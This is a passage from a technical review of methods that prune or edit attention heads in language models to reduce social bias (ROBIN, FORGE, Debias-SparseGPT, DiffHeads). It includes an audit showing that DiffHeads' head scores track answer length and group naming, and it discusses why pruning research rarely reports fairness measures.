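The table compares ROBIN with zeroing the 20 heads that rank highest by average gradient. The pronoun gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities of the two pronouns. Each cell gives three values, in order: the intact model, after zeroing, and after ROBIN. For the two BERT models, the last column gives pseudo-perplexity.

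| Model | Pronoun gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46.0 → 20.7 → 19.1 | 12.1 → 13.4 → 12.0 |
| DistilBERT | 10.8 → 2.2 → 2.5 | 13.6 → 25.2 → 14.5 |
| GPT-2 | 15.3 → 10.5 → 9.8 | 71.4 → 96.3 → 75.6 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.7 → 4.5 → 7.0 | 126.2 → 311.9 → 135.3 |

ROBIN raised perplexity by at most 7.2%, and did not raise it on BERT. Zeroing heads more than doubled perplexity on DistilGPT-2. The two approaches had at least 15 of their 20 chosen heads in common, so the difference comes mainly from how they modify the heads.

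The evidence that ROBIN reduces bias is weaker. ROBIN chose the heads, estimated the directions and measured the pronoun gap on the same WinoBias data. On StereoSet, the preference for stereotyped answers moved slightly further from the ideal of 50% in BERT, GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2.

The ranking also doesn't measure bias directly. It uses the size of the gradient of the ordinary loss on the pronouns, averaged over both sentences of each pair. A head that narrows the gap between "he" and "she" could therefore rank as high as one that widens it. ROBIN uses the contrast between the sentences only to find directions to remove.

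ROBIN leaves the heads in place, so it doesn't make the model smaller, and the extra subtraction slowed the models by 7% to 11%. It could replace FASP for reducing bias, but not for saving memory or computation.

### Editing weights instead of removing heads

*FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves all the heads in place and changes weights elsewhere. The method generates a continuation of a prompt and finds where a classifier's toxicity rating first passes a threshold. It deletes nearby words one at a time to find the one that contributes most to the toxicity, then tries the model's other likely choices at that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable. Next it edits the weights so that the model is more likely to choose an acceptable word. It keeps the edit only if the toxicity of the whole continuation does not rise by more than a small tolerance.

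One version edits the output matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for each possible next word. The other edits feed-forward layers and changes them only in directions that ordinary text seldom uses. The team compared both with Attention Pruning, but only on GPT-2.

| Method on GPT-2 | Toxicity gap | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Pruning | −73.9% | −66.0% | +19.2% |
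| FORGE, output matrix | −72.3% | −70.9% | +7.4% |
| FORGE, feed-forward layers | −94.1% | −91.4% | +3.1% |

The feed-forward version did better than Attention Pruning on all three measures. The output-matrix version had a slightly larger gap but raised perplexity much less. The fall in average toxicity could explain most of the improvement in the gap.

The size of these reductions also depends heavily on the test. Hsu and colleagues measured a 74% reduction for Attention Pruning on GPT-2, while Dasu and colleagues had measured 37% with almost the same increase in perplexity. The two teams used different toxicity classifiers and prompts, so percentages from separate papers are a poor basis for comparing methods.

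FORGE has the advantage of having been tested on newer models. The feed-forward version reduced the gap by 77.8% on Qwen2.5-3B while raising perplexity by only 0.1%. On Llama-3.2-1B, it almost eliminated the gap but raised perplexity by 20%. Like ROBIN, FORGE leaves the model at its original size.

### Pruning single weights with a bias term

*Debias-SparseGPT* does remove parts of the model, though only single weights. To SparseGPT's goal of keeping each layer's output close to the original, it adds a term for pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Let $X_0$ and $X_1$ be a layer's inputs for the two sentences, and let $E$ be the difference between the original and pruned weights. The method minimises

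$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|E X_0\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|E X_1\|^2 + \|E (X_0 - X_1)\|^2$$

The last term penalises errors that differ between the two sentences. If pruning shifts a single output by 1 for both sentences, the total is 1, but if it shifts the output by 1 for one and by −1 for the other, the total is 5. The method is therefore designed to preserve whatever contrast the original model made between the sentences. Its purpose is to stop pruning from adding bias, not to remove existing bias.

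Two of its tests are BBQ and UnQover, a similar set of questions whose correct answer is always "not stated". The table shows results with one weight removed from every four. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| Model and method | Perplexity | UnQover (%) | BBQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 6.99 | 30.1 | 76.4 |
| SparseGPT | 8.17 | 35.6 | 67.1 |
| Debias-SparseGPT | 8.19 | 60.5 | 70.7 |
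| Qwen-2.5-7B, intact | 7.14 | 73.2 | 86.3 |
| SparseGPT | 7.92 | 70.6 | 85.4 |
| Debias-SparseGPT | 7.92 | 74.4 | 86.6 |

Adding the bias term raises perplexity by almost nothing beyond the increase from pruning itself. Llama's UnQover score doubled after pruning, which is hard to explain because the objective gives no reason to expect the pruned model to beat the intact one. On BBQ, the pruned Llama scored below the intact model.

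The advantage also shrank or disappeared under heavier pruning. With two of every four weights removed from Qwen, the bias-aware method scored 24.9% on UnQover, below SparseGPT's 28.5%, and perplexity more than doubled to 16.2. Adding 256 ordinary conversations to the calibration data raised the bias-aware method's score to 47.3% and SparseGPT's to 42.5%.

The paper presents its method as the first pruning method of this kind to include a fairness objective. *Less Is More?* had proposed another fairness-aware rule in 2025, which targets individual weights with low activations but high gradients.

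## Whether a head's bias score measures bias

Researchers usually judge bias-aware head removal by whether a bias measure falls afterwards. A fall doesn't prove that the score identified heads that carry bias, because removing those heads might change something else that also affects the measure. Alam examined this problem for DiffHeads, a method Han, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*.

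### How DiffHeads chooses heads

Han and colleagues asked models to choose between social groups, for instance whether men or women are more trustworthy. They told the model either to answer directly, without reasoning, or to think step by step. Across eight models, an average of 51.8% of the direct answers were unfair, compared with 9.4% of the answers with reasoning. They suspected that direct answers depend on a small set of biased heads that are mostly inactive when the model reasons. DiffHeads looks for these heads as follows:

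1. Put every question to the model in both styles.
2. Have a second language model label the answers. Declining to choose counts as fair, and picking one of the groups counts as unfair.
3. Score every head on the fair answers and, separately, on the unfair ones.
4. Standardise the scores within each layer.
5. Mask the heads that rank among the top $k$ for unfair answers but not for fair ones.

The score of head $h$ on one answer is

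$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Bigl[\text{Att}_h(x)_r^{\top}\,\bar{v}\Bigr]_+^2$$

Here $R$ is the set of tokens in the answer, $\text{Att}_h(x)_r$ is the vector that the head adds at token $r$, and $\bar{v}$ is an average vector computed from the answer's own tokens. The brackets turn negative values into zero. Suppose $\bar{v}$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the head adds (2, 1) at one token and (−1, 0) at another. The inner products are 2.0 and −0.6, so the score is the average of 4 and 0, which is 2.

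The table shows the percentage of direct answers that the judge called unfair. In the two-turn version, the user asks who is more trustworthy and names the two groups only in a second message.

| Model and conversation | Intact | Random heads masked | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one turn | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two turns | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, one turn | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
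| Qwen-2.5-7B, two turns | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

In the version published in July 2026, Han and colleagues put the overall reduction at 49.4% for direct answers and 40.3% for answers with reasoning, "without harming model utility". The claim about utility is roughly true of Qwen, which lost about two points on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Llama lost more, falling from 86.3% to 82.1% in mathematics and from 58.8% to 52.1% in general knowledge.

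An earlier experiment on Qwen is harder to interpret. Masking the heads linked with unfair answers changed the unfairness score by up to 18 points for direct answers and 60 for answers with reasoning, far more than masking the heads linked with fair answers. Han and colleagues plot only the size of the change, but they describe it in the text as an increase. If these heads produced bias, masking them should have lowered the score.

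### A strong correlation with answer length

Alam repeated the procedure on the same two models, using 60 questions to choose heads and 80 others to test the result. Alam classified each answer by applying rules to its first 250 characters instead of using a judge model. An answer counted as unfair if it chose a group, fair if it declined or hedged, and otherwise unclassifiable. Qwen's direct answers were again unfair more often (80%) than its answers with reasoning (22.5%).

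But the fair answers were also much longer. Qwen's fair answers averaged 105 tokens and its unfair ones 35, because naming a group takes fewer words than explaining a refusal to choose. Alam therefore gave each head a second score, which compared long answers with short ones without using the fairness labels.

Heads with high scores for unfair answers tended to have low scores for long ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.950 on Qwen and −0.768 on Llama. Of the ten heads that DiffHeads ranked highest, nine on Qwen and eight on Llama were also among the ten most strongly associated with short answers.

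Chance could not explain this, because bias scores from two halves of the data agreed closely and the agreement vanished when Alam shuffled the labels. Several other checks suggested that the scores reflected answer length. DiffHeads seemed to have found heads for short answers, but all of this evidence came from data in which nearly every unfair answer was short.

### Separating length from the label

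To separate answer length from fairness, Alam put the same 60 questions to Qwen with four prompts. Two were the original prompts, a third asked the model to state its choice and then explain it at length, and a fourth asked for one short sentence. The new prompts produced the long unfair answers and short fair answers that the original data lacked. Alam kept the ten selected heads fixed and computed their scores on the 220 answers that the rules could classify.

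Over all the answers together, the heads' scores still had a correlation of −0.758 with length. The correlations within each prompt were very different.

| Prompt | Correlation with length | Correlation with the unfair label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.68 | 0.78 |
| Step by step | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Choice with long explanation | −0.28 | 0.39 |
| One short sentence | −0.03 | 0.73 |

Combining the prompts can create a correlation that no single prompt has. Suppose one prompt produces answers of about 10 tokens with head scores near 5, and another produces answers of about 100 tokens with scores near 1. Length and score then correlate strongly over the whole set, even if longer answers to the same prompt score no lower.

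With the short-sentence prompt, length explained at most 1% of the variation in scores. But those answers averaged ten tokens and varied little in length, so length had little chance to matter, which makes the result less decisive than Alam thinks. It does show that the scores can follow the label when length is almost constant.

Comparing the prompts gives better evidence that the heads don't simply respond to length. Alam's estimate of the prompt's own effect on the score was positive for the shortest answers (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384), but negative for those in between (about 165). A head that simply responded to length wouldn't produce that pattern. Alam predicted before the experiment that the heads would track length.

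The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in scores, while length and label together explained 52%. The prompts differ in wording and requested format, so it is unclear which of these differences the heads respond to.

### Unfairness or naming a group

The scores correlated with the unfair label under every prompt, which is consistent with DiffHeads but could also reflect whether an answer names a group. Under the rules, an answer can be labelled unfair only if it names a group, and short fair answers, such as those saying that leadership does not depend on gender, rarely do. Under the short-sentence prompt, the unfair label matched the presence of a group's name in 59 of 60 cases. Length and the label together explained 55% of the variation in scores, while length and the presence of a group's name explained 53%.

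A head that merely helps produce the word "men" could therefore score as high as one that makes the model prefer men. Alam measured the overlap only in short answers. It may be weaker in longer ones, which have room to mention both groups while declining to choose between them.

The label also differs from stereotype bias in a more basic way, because it mainly measures how often a model chooses an answer instead of declining. This is true of both Han and colleagues' judge and Alam's rules. A model that picked men for half the questions and women for the other half, with no pattern, would be 100% unfair by this measure, and one that declined every question would score zero, whatever associations it had learned.

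### What happened when Alam masked the heads

The description of DiffHeads doesn't specify exactly how to compute $\bar{v}$. Alam tried two versions, one using vectors from the model's last layer and one using vectors from the same layer as the head. Each version selected ten heads, but only about two heads were in both sets. The table shows how masking each set affected results on the 80 test questions.

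| Model and source of $\bar{v}$ | Unfair answers (%) | Unclassifiable answers after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, last layer | 76.2 → 77.5 | 0 |
| Qwen, same layer | 76.2 → 87.3 | 1 |
| Llama, same layer | 70.8 → 79.5 | 7 |
| Llama, last layer | 70.8 → 58.2 | 25 |

Three of the four selections failed to reduce unfairness. The fourth appeared to reduce it by 12.7 points, but Alam excluded that result because the masked model gave so many unclassifiable answers. Of the 55 answers that could be classified, 32 were unfair. Counting the other 25 as fair would have lowered the rate from 58% to 40%, making damage to the model look like an even larger reduction in unfairness. Alam admits making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

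A positive control showed that the experiment could detect effects of masking heads.

The heads were also not where Han and colleagues expected them. They had located the bias in a small group of heads in the late layers. In Alam's data the last four layers held about 7% of the heads' total preference for unfair answers in each model, when an even spread would have given them 14% in Qwen and 12.5% in Llama. (These figures use the same-layer version, but the last-layer version showed no significant concentration in late layers either.)

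Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than masking heads. Alam's questions gave the model a role that encouraged biased answers. On 61 questions, 97% of Qwen's direct answers were unfair with that role and 18% without it. With an explicit instruction to be fair, 28% were unfair.

### Choosing and judging heads by the same label

DiffHeads selects heads using a judge's labels, then counts how many answers the same judge labels unfair after those heads are masked. Testing on new questions guards against selecting heads that fit the first set by chance. This testing doesn't help if the judge's definition of unfairness is wrong, because the error affects both the selection and the test. If refusing to choose counts as fair, the method can lower that count by making the model decline to choose more often, without changing what it associates with each group.

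The score is partly circular because it compares each head with a reference vector $\bar{v}$ that the head helped to produce. This vector comes from the answer's tokens, and the heads contributed to both the answer and its vectors.

A second, independent measure of bias would be a better test. Yang and colleagues recognised this when they chose heads with a word-association test and then checked them with pronoun probabilities. According to Alam, later methods did not include this second check.

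### Why one random control is too few

A random control shows how much bias changes when an engineer masks the same number of heads without considering bias. Depth can matter too, so Alam drew ten control sets for each model by replacing each selected head with a random one from the same layer.

On Qwen, the usable sets gave unfairness rates from 64% to 100%, and two of them reduced unfairness by a statistically significant amount, although nobody had chosen them for that purpose. Han and colleagues report only one random baseline for each setting. Even if a bias score is useless, the heads it selects will beat a single random set about half the time. Their chance of beating all of ten random sets is 1 in 11, and it falls to 1 in 20 with 19 sets.

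The original DiffHeads results probably weren't due to a lucky choice of heads, though. Masking the heads DiffHeads chose lowered Llama's unfairness by 29 points in one-turn conversations, whereas the best of Alam's usable random sets lowered it by about 10. The two studies used different questions and labels, so the comparison is rough.

Incoherent text is probably not the whole explanation either, since the masked Llama still solved 82% of the mathematics problems. But Han and colleagues did not report how many of its answers to the fairness questions were coherent. Greater evasiveness could also account for much of the reduction.

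### How far the audit goes

Alam's small number of test questions is unlikely to have hidden an effect as large as the one Han and colleagues reported, since halving Qwen's unfairness would have changed about 30 of its 80 answers. However, Alam chose heads with 60 questions, while Han and colleagues had 2,516, and a larger and more varied set might have selected different heads. The close agreement between halves of the data makes this less likely, but both halves contained the same kind of question.

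Alam's method also differed from the original in other ways. Alam stored the models' weights in four bits to save memory, and did not test whether this changed the head scores. The score used only the first 64 tokens of each answer. Alam also had no confirmation from the original code that either version of $\bar{v}$ was the intended one, so a third version might work better.

One person, Alam, checked the labels that the rules gave 120 answers and agreed with 87% of them. Agreement was 91% for answers within the 250 characters that the rules process, but 70% for longer ones. Masking the selected heads more than doubled the length of the answers, so the rules were less reliable on the masked models. Alam estimates that correcting for this would raise these models' measured unfairness, but the correction is based on very few examples.

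The audit reproduced one method on two models. Alam concludes only that this procedure fails to show that bias has been located in attention heads, not that it can't be. Han and colleagues might still have found heads that matter, but we can't tell from their score and test whether those heads carry bias.

### Which criticisms reach FASP and Attention Pruning

FASP removes a head and measures the change in the toxicity gap, and Attention Pruning does the same for sets of heads. Neither method compares heads between fair and unfair answers, so the problem with answer length doesn't apply to them. The problem of the circular reference vector doesn't apply either, because neither method uses a reference vector.

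Both are circular in their choice of measure, because they select heads by the toxicity gap and then report success in the same gap, using the same classifier. Suppose the classifier rates text as more toxic whenever it contains the word "trans". A head that copies this word from the prompt into the continuation would then appear to carry bias, and removing it would narrow the gap even if the model's output about trans people were otherwise unchanged. Testing on race or age wouldn't help, since the classifier might also rate text as more toxic when it names those groups. Dasu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their method would work with other bias measures.

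Both methods also have weak random controls. Alam notes that FASP's control is a single estimate at one pruning rate, while Dasu and colleagues report the best of several random results. Taking the best result makes the control harder to beat on bias, but it also favours damaged models, whose text can look fair. Neither team counted how many of the continuations it used to measure bias were broken.

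Dasu and colleagues could build a much better control with little extra work. They had already measured the toxicity gap in tens of thousands of randomly pruned versions of each model to train their prediction networks. They could compare the heads chosen by Attention Pruning with random sets that give similar perplexity. They would need to use the same sample of prompts for both, because they tested the random versions on only a fraction of the prompts.

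### Other attempts to locate bias in 2026

ROBIN, which removes a few directions from selected heads' outputs, avoids the length problem by using pairs of sentences that differ only in their pronouns. But the gender contrast in such pairs is also a difference between two words, so a head that processes pronouns can look like a head that carries bias. Jahan presents the selected heads as candidates for inspection, not as a causal explanation. The study has no random-head control, and Jahan says a full test would need separate data for ranking heads, finding the directions and measuring bias.

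In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) found a wide gap between locating information about stereotypes and changing what a model does. D'Souza trained a small classifier to tell stereotyped sentences from anti-stereotyped ones using the outputs of a model's attention heads. The classifier was right 73% of the time on GPT-2 and 80% on Llama-3.2-1B. Removing about 5% of the numbers in those outputs, chosen for their importance to the classifier, reduced its accuracy to chance.

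Setting the most important numbers inside the language models to zero barely changed their preferences. The average StereoSet score moved from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama, where 50 is ideal. One likely reason is that the heads were not the source of the information. A classifier that saw only GPT-2's initial word vectors, before any attention layer, also reached 73%. The classifier may have learned partly from the words themselves, since a stereotyped sentence might contain "dirty" where its counterpart has "clean".

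*CausalDetox* (2026) looks for heads that are both necessary and sufficient for toxic text, then either adjusts the model's internal vectors for each input or fine-tunes the model. On three collections of toxic text, it reduced overall toxicity by up to 5.34% more than competing methods, but that result does not show whether differences between groups changed.

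## Why fairness is rarely part of the criterion

The disputes over bias scores involve a small group of papers. Most research on head pruning doesn't use such scores, and much of it doesn't test the pruned models for bias either. Of six papers from 2025 and 2026 that score heads by importance, none reports a fairness measure among its main results.

| Paper | What it reports about the pruned models |
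|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Quality and stability on language and image tasks |
| Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues | Perplexity on three collections of text, accuracy on six multiple-choice tests |
| Dewage and colleagues | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, scores on three language-understanding tasks |
| *Greedy-Gnorm* | Accuracy on one task per model, model size |
| Sheth and colleagues | Accuracy on three reasoning tests, perplexity |
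| Sok and colleagues | Perplexity, accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, three tests of generated answers, three tests with long documents |

The six papers are a small, unsystematic sample that excludes papers about bias. Only five of them remove whole heads, because Sheth and colleagues score the heads but then remove single weights. Older work looks similar, though. Dasu and colleagues cite five earlier pruning papers and say that none of the methods accounts for fairness.

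Some of the six mention wider risks. Sok and colleagues leave the effect on social bias open in their ethics statement, but they also warn there that pruning could amplify bias against particular groups, and they advise testing pruned models for discrimination before deployment. Sheth and colleagues are concerned that cheaper models may be easier to misuse, and they leave the interaction between compression and safety measures to future research. Choi and colleagues write that their work has many potential consequences for society, but that they feel no need to highlight any of them.

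### What counts as success

The best-documented explanation is how researchers define the task. Choi and colleagues describe head pruning as removing heads "with minimal impact on end-task performance". The stated goal of *Greedy-Gnorm* is to remove redundant heads while preserving accuracy. Under these definitions, a method can succeed completely regardless of its effect on bias.

This definition does not ensure that a pruned model's biases come from the original rather than from the pruning, because a model can keep its performance without keeping its behaviour. When Choi and colleagues removed 30% of BERT's heads by gradient score, its result on a sentence-similarity task fell only from 94.0 to 93.8, but its stability, which they measure against the unpruned model, was 79%. Many individual answers had probably changed, and neither number measures whether the changes affected some groups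 more than others.

Researchers add new measures when the old ones prove inadequate. Sok and colleagues found that perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy ranked pruning methods differently on Llama-3.1-8B, and they give this as their reason for also testing generated answers and long documents. Researchers may leave out bias because the evidence that head pruning makes it worse is thin and inconsistent. If so, the omission partly sustains itself, since the evidence will stay thin as long as few teams measure bias. This explanation is an inference, as none of the six papers explains why it reports no fairness measure.

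Another likely reason is that pruning researchers are still struggling to keep heavily pruned models working. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues write that pruning is not used in practice because it can't shrink models enough, and they argue for removing at least 90% of the parameters. At that level, their own method raises the perplexity of Qwen3-14B from 8.6 to 1,307. Measuring the bias of such a model would be of little use. But this doesn't explain why fairness is left out at milder levels, such as the 12.5% pruning that Sok and colleagues tested, where the models remain usable.

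### Missing labels and gradients

Calibration text usually has no group labels, so an engineer can't use it to compute a separate importance score for each group. Web text such as C4 doesn't record who wrote each passage, and guessing a writer's group from the text would introduce errors. This is a plausible reason for leaving fairness out, though none of the six papers gives it.

The samples are also very small. Choi and colleagues compute their scores from 32 examples. If a group supplies 2% of the available text, a random sample of 32 has a 52% chance of containing nothing from that group. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues report that earlier research found a single sequence of text works about as well as several for choosing which attention layers to remove. Dasu and colleagues used a far larger set of prompts, but it still contained few for the smallest subgroup.

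Dewage and colleagues use no calibration data, and present this as an advantage because the choice of heads then doesn't depend on a particular sample. Their score therefore can't be skewed towards a group that is common in a calibration sample. But it also can't show that a head matters mainly to one group, unless the size of the head's weights happens to reflect this.

*Greedy-Gnorm* assumes that the calibration data are representative of the text the model will process in use, and warns that a mismatch can lead to a wrong ranking of heads. A group that is rare in the calibration data but common among users would be one such mismatch, although the paper doesn't discuss groups.

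In one experiment, however, *Greedy-Gnorm* already had labels for the groups, because the model it prunes identifies the language of a text. Pruning lowers the model's accuracy by about nine percentage points. The size of the model's final layer implies that it distinguishes 20 languages. If the test has the same number of texts in each, every language might have lost about nine points. Or the model might now fail on almost nine in ten texts in two languages and do as well as before on the other 18. The paper reports only the average, although the correct answers used to compute it would also give the accuracy for each language.

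Missing labels are an even weaker explanation for the absence of stereotype tests. These tests come with their own sentences, which name the groups they compare, so an engineer can run them on any pruned language model.

A more technical obstacle is that the toxicity gap has no convenient gradient, though it is again an inference that this helps keep fairness out of the criterion. Not all bias measures have this problem. Yang and colleagues differentiated a word-association test, and the difference between a model's log-probabilities for two fixed answers also has a gradient. Alam recommends scoring fixed answers for a separate reason, to avoid confusing bias with the form of a free response.

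Some pruning methods don't need gradients. Coello de Portugal Mecke et al. and Sheth et al. both rank heads by masking them, and could have measured bias the same way, though this would have taken more computation.

### Disagreement about measures and groups

Researchers disagree about how to measure bias. Alam cites Blodgett and colleagues, who argue that bias measures often lack a clear account of what they are meant to measure. Dasu and colleagues distinguish intrinsic bias, which researchers may look for in a model's internal vectors, from extrinsic bias, which appears in a particular use. Their example of extrinsic bias is a finding that classifiers were twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. They tested only the toxicity gap because their computing resources were limited.

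This disagreement may keep pruning researchers from using any fairness measure, though this is an inference. The disagreement should matter less for reporting results than for ranking heads. A paper can report a toxicity gap, a stereotype score and a group gap side by side, just as Sok and colleagues report perplexity alongside accuracy. Ranking requires a single number for each head, so someone has to decide how much extra perplexity to accept for a smaller gap. Dasu and colleagues used different weightings for different models.

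A general-purpose model also has no fixed list of affected groups. The developers of a network that diagnoses skin disease can name the patients it should work for, but a chatbot may have users in any country and write about anyone. Dasu and colleagues tested only five of the 13 kinds of bias in HolisticBias. Protecting the groups on a list could also harm others. When Zayed and colleagues pruned DistilGPT-2 to reduce gender bias, its religious bias increased slightly.

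Researchers accept a similar difficulty when they measure performance, since no benchmark covers everything people might ask a language model. A team that reports results on eight multiple-choice tests could also report results for a few groups, as long as it doesn't present them as a complete test of fairness.

### What it costs to measure bias

The amount of computation needed is a documented obstacle to including fairness, at least for measures that need generated text. The gradient score, by contrast, covers all the heads at once. Dewage and colleagues computed their gradient baseline from only 32 samples of 512 tokens, or about 16,000 tokens.

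Measuring the toxicity gap is much slower. Dasu and colleagues report that measuring bias and perplexity once for Llama 2 7B takes about 13 minutes on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. Testing each of the model's 1,024 heads once would therefore take about 220 hours on one GPU, or just over nine days. FASP could save some of this time because it protects 30% of the heads before it measures bias. Testing the remaining 717 would take about 155 hours, plus the time to measure perplexity without each protected head.

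The GPU time needed grows with both the number of heads and the time per measurement. If a larger model had five times as many heads and each measurement took ten times as long, testing every head once would take about 11,000 GPU hours.

Attention Pruning needed about 1,900 GPU hours of preparation for Llama 2, which covered some 27,000 pruned versions of the model. That is only about four minutes per version, probably because each measurement used a fraction of the bias prompts. At that speed, testing every head once would take about 70 hours instead of 220, but the results would be noisier.

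Researchers also sometimes accept a lot of computation to preserve performance. Sheth and colleagues test each head on every problem in their calibration set, which takes about 390,000 to 790,000 runs for a model with 1,024 heads. Each run only measures the loss on a known answer, so it takes less computation than generating a new one. *Greedy-Gnorm* describes the extra computation for its repeated rescoring as a trade-off for a more stable ranking. Whether a bias score takes too much computation therefore depends partly on priorities, although 220 hours would be too much for many teams.

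Measuring the toxicity gap of a finished model takes far less time than ranking its heads by that gap. At the reported speed, measuring Llama 2 once before pruning and once after would take about 26 minutes. Testing ten pruned versions, with three rounds of text generation for each, would take six and a half hours. The time needed is a good reason to leave the toxicity gap out of the ranking, but it doesn't justify omitting the gap from the results.

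### Handling fairness at another stage

The strongest defence of leaving fairness out of the criterion is that pruning may be the wrong stage to address it. Dasu and colleagues list many alternatives. Developers can balance the training data by adding copies of sentences with the groups swapped, or penalise biased output during training. After training, they can block harmful words or replace biased ones as the model writes. The organisation that deploys a model also knows more about its users than the researchers who prune it. It can revise a prompt or a filter when a problem appears, whereas restoring a deleted head requires the original weights.

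Leaving bias out of the ranking also makes it more useful for evaluation. If an engineer chooses heads by loss, the toxicity gap gives more independent evidence about the pruned model because it wasn't used to choose the heads.

Alam's audit of DiffHeads also gives some evidence that other remedies work better. Removing the role that encouraged biased answers lowered Qwen's rate of unfair answers by 79 percentage points, and an instruction to be fair lowered it by 69. All the answers under both prompts were coherent and could be classified. Alam estimates that masking the heads DiffHeads selected had zero effect, with a 95% confidence interval of ±6.3 points.

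This comparison probably overstates the case for prompts. Alam had added the role to provoke biased answers, so removing it shows how much bias a prompt can create rather than how well a prompt can reduce it. A developer also can't stop every user from writing a similar role. The instruction to be fair is closer to a real remedy. The audit found no good evidence that DiffHeads had selected biased heads, so DiffHeads' failure to reduce bias is weak evidence against FASP or Attention Pruning.

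Prompts and filters also suit some problems better than others. An instruction may keep a model from choosing between two social groups, but it is less likely to help the model process a dialect after pruning has removed the heads needed for it. A filter can block an insult but can't correct a wrong answer.

Alam tested the prompts with all of Qwen's heads in place, so they might work less well on a pruned model. In a separate test, Alam masked ten heads that ranked high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. On 80 questions, this turned eight of Qwen's fair answers and 13 of Llama-3.1-8B's into unfair ones, and neither model changed an unfair answer to a fair one. Masking about 1% of a model's heads can therefore weaken its tendency to decline unfair questions, and later remedies may depend on that tendency.

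Alam chose those heads because they were linked to fair answers, and a conventional importance score might have kept them. But ordinary web text probably contains few refusals, so a score computed on it could rank such heads low. None of the six papers tested this.

Some pruning methods also leave out fairness training after pruning. Sheth et al. and Dewage et al. both present it as an advantage that their methods involve no further training. The models that Sheth et al. pruned had already been through instruction training, which teaches a model how to respond to users. If pruning damages what a model learned from that training, their method includes no later training to repair it.

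Whichever remedy a developer prefers, someone still has to test the pruned model with it in place. Results for the original model are not enough, since Mistral gave far more stereotyped answers after weight pruning that barely raised its perplexity. The test also has to count incoherent answers. Alam warns that a developer who looks only at the bias score could release a more damaged model, thinking it is fairer. Alam also warns against treating the audit as permission to stop measuring bias.

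Sok and colleagues leave bias testing to whoever deploys the model. A deployer can test the final prompt and filters, which the researchers never see. But a deployer who receives only the pruned model can't tell which of its biases came from pruning. The researchers have both the original and pruned models and already run them through the same performance tests, so they could add a bias test to that comparison.
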